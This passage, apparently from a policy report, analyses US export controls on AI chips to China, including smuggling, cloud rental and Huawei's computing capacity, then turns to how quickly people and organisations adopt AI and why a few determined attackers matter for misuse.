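| October 2023 | Extended the rules to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more machines |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the much weaker H20, then agreed that summer to allow sales for a share of the revenue |
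| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Began to judge licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |

Before January 2026, US officials normally refused licences to sell China chips as good as the H200. Under the new policy, they could approve a sale if an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips, the seller had shown that American customers wouldn't go short, and China would get no more than half as much computing power from that product as American customers did. In June 2026, the government also used export law against the Claude models.

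The repeated changes gave Chinese companies chances to buy chips. DeepSeek trained the general model behind R1 on 2,048 H800 chips, a type that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. When a rule sets a performance limit, the seller has an incentive to design a product just below it, and the government then has to notice and respond.

Helen Toner, whose research centre helped make the case for controlling chipmaking machines, told 80,000 Hours that the purpose of the chip controls kept changing too. Officials first talked about Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, although most weapons and surveillance systems don't need huge data-centre chips. Then they talked about China's ability to train advanced AI, which Toner thinks is a more sensible goal. Later David Sacks described winning as having a larger share of the chip market, which would mean selling more chips to China.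 These changes make it hard to judge whether the controls have succeeded.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the earlier controls were denying China computing power it couldn't soon replace.

In 2025 the Chinese government told companies not to buy some of the Nvidia chips whose sale to China Washington was debating. Toner thought this might be a bargaining position, but Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would cut them off and that they needed their own chip industry. A purchase ban protects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, from a better competitor while Huawei improves.

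### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning it can in theory do as many calculations per second as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 would therefore have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

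Epoch AI estimated this from satellite photographs of buildings and cooling equipment, company statements, and estimates of how many chips Huawei can get. The result could be quite inaccurate, but it is unlikely to be wrong by enough to close such a large gap. The measure also somewhat overstates Huawei's position, because it counts calculations and ignores software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

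However, a single site is a poor guide to a country's computing power. Chinese companies can spread their chips over many sites, and the size of the biggest one depends partly on how much its owner wants to spend. Horinger's capacity also more than quadrupled in 14 months, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025.

Measured in time, Huawei is more than two years behind. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened the first Colossus with about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, about 27 months later.

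The export controls are probably a major cause. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei can't make enough chips, and the controls cover both the best chipmaking machines and the memory it needs. Epoch AI considers memory the tightest bottleneck now. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

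Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia 99 times Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories made that year, it would have 11 times its domestic supply, and its output would be 11/99, or about 11%, of Nvidia's. This is a forecast, but it suggests that smuggled memory alone wouldn't let Huawei catch up soon.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made computing power

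People also smuggle finished chips. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its rules properly because it doesn't know enough about who is using the chips. Smuggling makes every estimate of Chinese computing power uncertain, and probably too low.

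*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that Chinese companies can rent advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, including kinds that Nvidia may not sell them, with no limit on how much each customer rents. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much they rent. Rented access is easier to cut off than access to smuggled chips, because a government could order the cloud companies to end it, but until that happens, controls on owning chips do little to limit their use.

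Huawei's chips are also becoming more useful. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests is easier than training, since it doesn't require tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks without a serious fault. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as starting to power training too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

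The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models on sale by only a few months, despite the much larger gap in chips. Copying, distillation and shared research probably explain part of this. Chinese developers may also have more computing power than Epoch AI can detect in satellite images. In addition, a company can train a very good model with far fewer chips than it would need to serve hundreds of millions of people.

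Without the chip controls, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, so these models don't show that the controls achieved nothing. *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were themselves cautious about their chances of catching up. The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. That may be one reason its developers publish weights, since customers abroad can then run the models on chips that the developers couldn't buy.

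### What makes an equipment control last

Toner suggests asking what a buyer will do if a sale is blocked. A government can't keep light bulbs from a country that can buy them anywhere. It has a much better chance with the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them and shipping one takes several jumbo jets.

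| Technology | Equipment | Skill | Suppliers | Buyer's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic centrifuges | Ordinary metalworking tools | A small team can learn it in a few years | None needed | Strong in a few states, weak in most |
| Communications satellites | Specialised parts and factories | Experienced engineers in several countries | Several, including some in allied countries | Commercial |
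| AI chips | Advanced factories and memory | Scarce, especially for software | Nvidia and a few others, with Huawei behind | Commercial and military |
| EUV machines | Extremely precise parts from many companies | Decades of experience | One | Commercial and military |

Satellites are far harder to build than basic centrifuges, but that didn't make the American controls on them effective, because European companies already had the skill and their governments didn't apply the American rule. The number of suppliers outside a control therefore matters more than how advanced the technology is. The control on EUV lithography machines depends on the Dutch government, which has never let ASML ship one to China.

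A control may not last even when the equipment has only one supplier. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. People can take their knowledge to new employers, much as Zippe took the Soviet centrifuge design to the West. Toner adds that the United States has enforced its rules on chipmaking machines less carefully than it should, partly because the debate has focused so much on chips.

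Whether a delay can become more permanent depends on the buyer's motive. Sweden could give up the bomb without making its people poorer, and its government had good reasons to do so. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a tool that its companies, hospitals and armed forces want. Few governments will choose that, so the restraint that did much to limit nuclear weapons is unlikely to do the same for AI as a whole. It might work for particular uses that most governments fear, such as designing biological weapons.

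Without such restraint, chip controls can delay China's largest AI projects but cannot keep any fixed capability out of reach. As training gets cheaper, a site the size of Horinger can produce models that only the biggest American data centres could have trained a few years before. A two-year delay could still decide which state first builds a much more powerful system. But the controls do almost nothing to delay a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on a rented server outside China.

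## From access to use: how quickly people take up what they can get

Restrictions on chips and models affect only people who would otherwise have used them. Many people who already have access to a capable model make little use of it. Some researchers think this slows the economic effects of AI more than any restriction does.

### Why access may not be the main limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its largest effects will take decades. The two computer scientists, who favour resilience over restriction, distinguish AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own speed. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, illustrates the distinction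 with an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

Many things can delay the use of a technology after it is invented. A model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. The model may also make up a legal case, so a firm needs a product that catches such mistakes. Workers then have to learn which tasks to give it, and the firm may have to reorganise its work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared this process to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout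 of the building.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but the effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They point out that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, beginning with o1, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

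Limited access explains part of that figure, because OpenAI at first offered o1 only to paying customers. Convenience seems to have mattered too. Use of thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to longer thinking automatically. The rise supports the claim that people weren't using what they could already get, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with one product change, without users having to learn anything.

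By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study how AI changes society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, which the 2025 essay barely discussed. They haven't seen such AI yet, and in their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

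Kapoor and colleagues still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They now treat such bottlenecks as the start of the analysis and ask, for instance, whether trials could safely be faster. The newsletter had already conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

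### The case for faster adoption

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, because more than 1.2 billion people used it in less than three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular version of this claim, a chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Facebook, Spotify or Netflix. They point out that social networks are of little use until other people join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT's growth also slowed, and it had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. These are good objections to the chart, but they weaken Microsoft's figure less because it covers almost three years. However, Microsoft's figure counts everyone who has ever tried an AI tool.

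AI agents may do much of the work of adoption themselves. An agent can read a company's documents, connect its computer systems and write the software it lacks, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can also explain to untrained workers what it is doing.

Programming provides some evidence that people take up AI quickly once they have access to it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the number of GitHub pull requests involving AI agents rose about 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. But uptake is unusually easy in programming, because programmers can test an agent's work on a computer and often need nobody's permission to use it. Uptake is harder in medicine, where an agent can't approve a drug or accept legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

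Slow adoption by customers also does little to hold back AI developers, because a developer that uses its best model for AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change how they work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in a lab in relative isolation.

### How long earlier technologies took

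*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

The oldest technologies took much longer than the average. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) discusses a later study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, which found mean lags of 130 years for spindles, dated to 1779, and 110 years for ships, dated to 1788.

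That study separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. Two countries might get their first telephones in the same year, for example, but one might end up with ten times as many per person. Over the two centuries, new technologies began to reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the growth in income gaps during the nineteenth century to late arrival, and the growth during the twentieth to less intensive use.

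Differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrink, but slowly. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that these gaps shrank by an average of 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in about 17 years. Gaps shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

These averages are a poor forecast for AI, because many of the older technologies needed heavy equipment that each country had to buy or build. Hosted AI arrives almost everywhere at once, except where developers or governments block it. The distinction between arrival and use is a better guide. If AI follows the twentieth-century pattern, poor countries will get it early but still gain less from it than rich ones.

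### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in a given period. It bases these on anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. The estimates are probably less reliable where people mostly use phones or services that Microsoft can't observe. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026.

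| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

About 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so the latest figure means that roughly a billion of them used AI that quarter.

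People in the richer North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the poorer South to use AI in early 2025, and 1.78 times as likely a year later. Use is therefore growing at nearly the same rate in both regions. Because the South started from a lower base, the gap in percentage points, which Microsoft emphasises, has still widened.

Much of the difference comes from internet use. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Among internet users, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, which reduces the ratio from 1.79 to 1.3. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak electricity supplies, skills, management and institutions as obstacles, and releasing a better model to everyone would not remove any of these obstacles.

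The United States is good evidence that access isn't the main limit in rich countries. Most leading developers are American, and their products usually go on sale there first. Yet only 33% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which put the country 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led the ranking in the first quarter with 70% and 63%.

South Korea shows that a better model can still make a large difference. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from about 31% in late 2025 to 41% by the middle of 2026. ChatGPT use there had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. A model's poor Korean is a barrier for someone who speaks little English, and a more capable model can lower it, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion.

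Official surveys suggest businesses are also adopting AI unevenly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although firms in both countries could buy the same leading models. Eurostat counts a firm if it uses any of several kinds of AI, including older ones such as speech recognition, so these figures don't show how much firms rely on AI.

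### Trying a tool and relying on it

People who use AI may not use it much. Narayanan's talk cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive, total labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures predate the spread of capable agents, which can work for hours after a short instruction, so hours of human use are becoming a less useful measure.

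Hospitals also try AI more widely than they rely on it. A study reported in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, found that 31.5% of American hospitals had built generative AI into their systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Large teaching hospitals and financially stronger ones were more likely to use it. In a Deloitte survey cited by HIT Consultant (2026), about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas, but only 2% did so throughout the organisation.

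Individual doctors are cautious too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% used a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In a later survey by the association, 86% of doctors said assurances about data privacy were critical to wider adoption, and 88% said thorough safety testing was. Doctors with those concerns may not use a tool even when their hospital has already paid for it.

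Managers are another obstacle. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 58% of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they couldn't have created a year earlier, but only 26% thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. The survey doesn't measure how much more these users would do under better management, but it suggests many workers learn to use AI faster than their employers can reorganise around it.

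### The cost of running a downloaded model

For people who want to run a powerful model themselves, access can still be the main problem. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with open weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation. But different tokens use different parameters, so the whole model has to stay in the chips' memory.

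An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them to hold the model, with almost no room left for users' requests. Those chips would cost about half a million dollars, based on the price of about $25,000 each implied by Solaiman and colleagues' figures for running Llama 3.1 405B.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, with fast connections between them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that the model runs more efficiently on a large group of chips connected this way. Fewer chips can also run it. AMD (2026) used eight of its MI355X chips, which have much more memory than an H100, though its aim was to help people evaluate the model quickly, not to get the best performance. A business with a server containing eight of these chips could use Kimi K3, but a large hosting company would get more answers from each chip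 and could probably sell them for less than the business would spend producing its own.

Most people will therefore use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company or wait for a smaller model that can do the same things. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If this trend holds for hacking, a model running on a good home computer could match what Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026 by about April 2027. This estimate is rough because a small model may match a large one on benchmarks but still do worse on long tasks.

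The price of a given capability also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic's vetted models have become much cheaper too. Lower prices help most when someone wants to run agents for hours or search millions of lines of code for flaws. They do little for a hospital that can afford the model but hasn't decided who would be responsible for its mistakes.

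### Why a few users are enough for misuse

Adoption figures describe what most people and organisations do, but the danger of misuse depends on a small number of early, determined users. If ten million people had the skill to set up an open-weight model for hacking, and one in 10,000 of them used it to commit crimes, there would be 1,000 attackers, far too few to show up in any survey of AI use. Each could attack many victims, because software that breaks into one computer often works on thousands of others.

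Criminals also avoid many of the barriers that slow everyone else, such as the need for a privacy review, a trained workforce or a manager's approval. They can tolerate unreliable tools too. A hospital couldn't use a system that succeeds only one time in ten, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, which suggests that the attempts needn't be expensive.

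Attackers face some bottlenecks too. To steal money, they have to find suitable victims and collect the money without being caught, and to make a biological weapon, they need materials and laboratory skills. These obstacles may limit the harm, but they are unrelated to how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI.

Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because defenders are often ordinary organisations. Hospitals that were slower to take up generative AI tended to be smaller and have less money, which probably also makes it harder for them to repair their computer systems quickly. A small-town waterworks that waits a long time for a budget is in a similar position.

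Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports short restrictions more than they might like. If most firms would take a year to make good use of a new model, a three-month delay does them little harm, but it could keep the model from casual attackers who would have used it in the first week. The delay mainly hurts honest early adopters, such as independent security researchers, who might have used those three months to find and report flaws.
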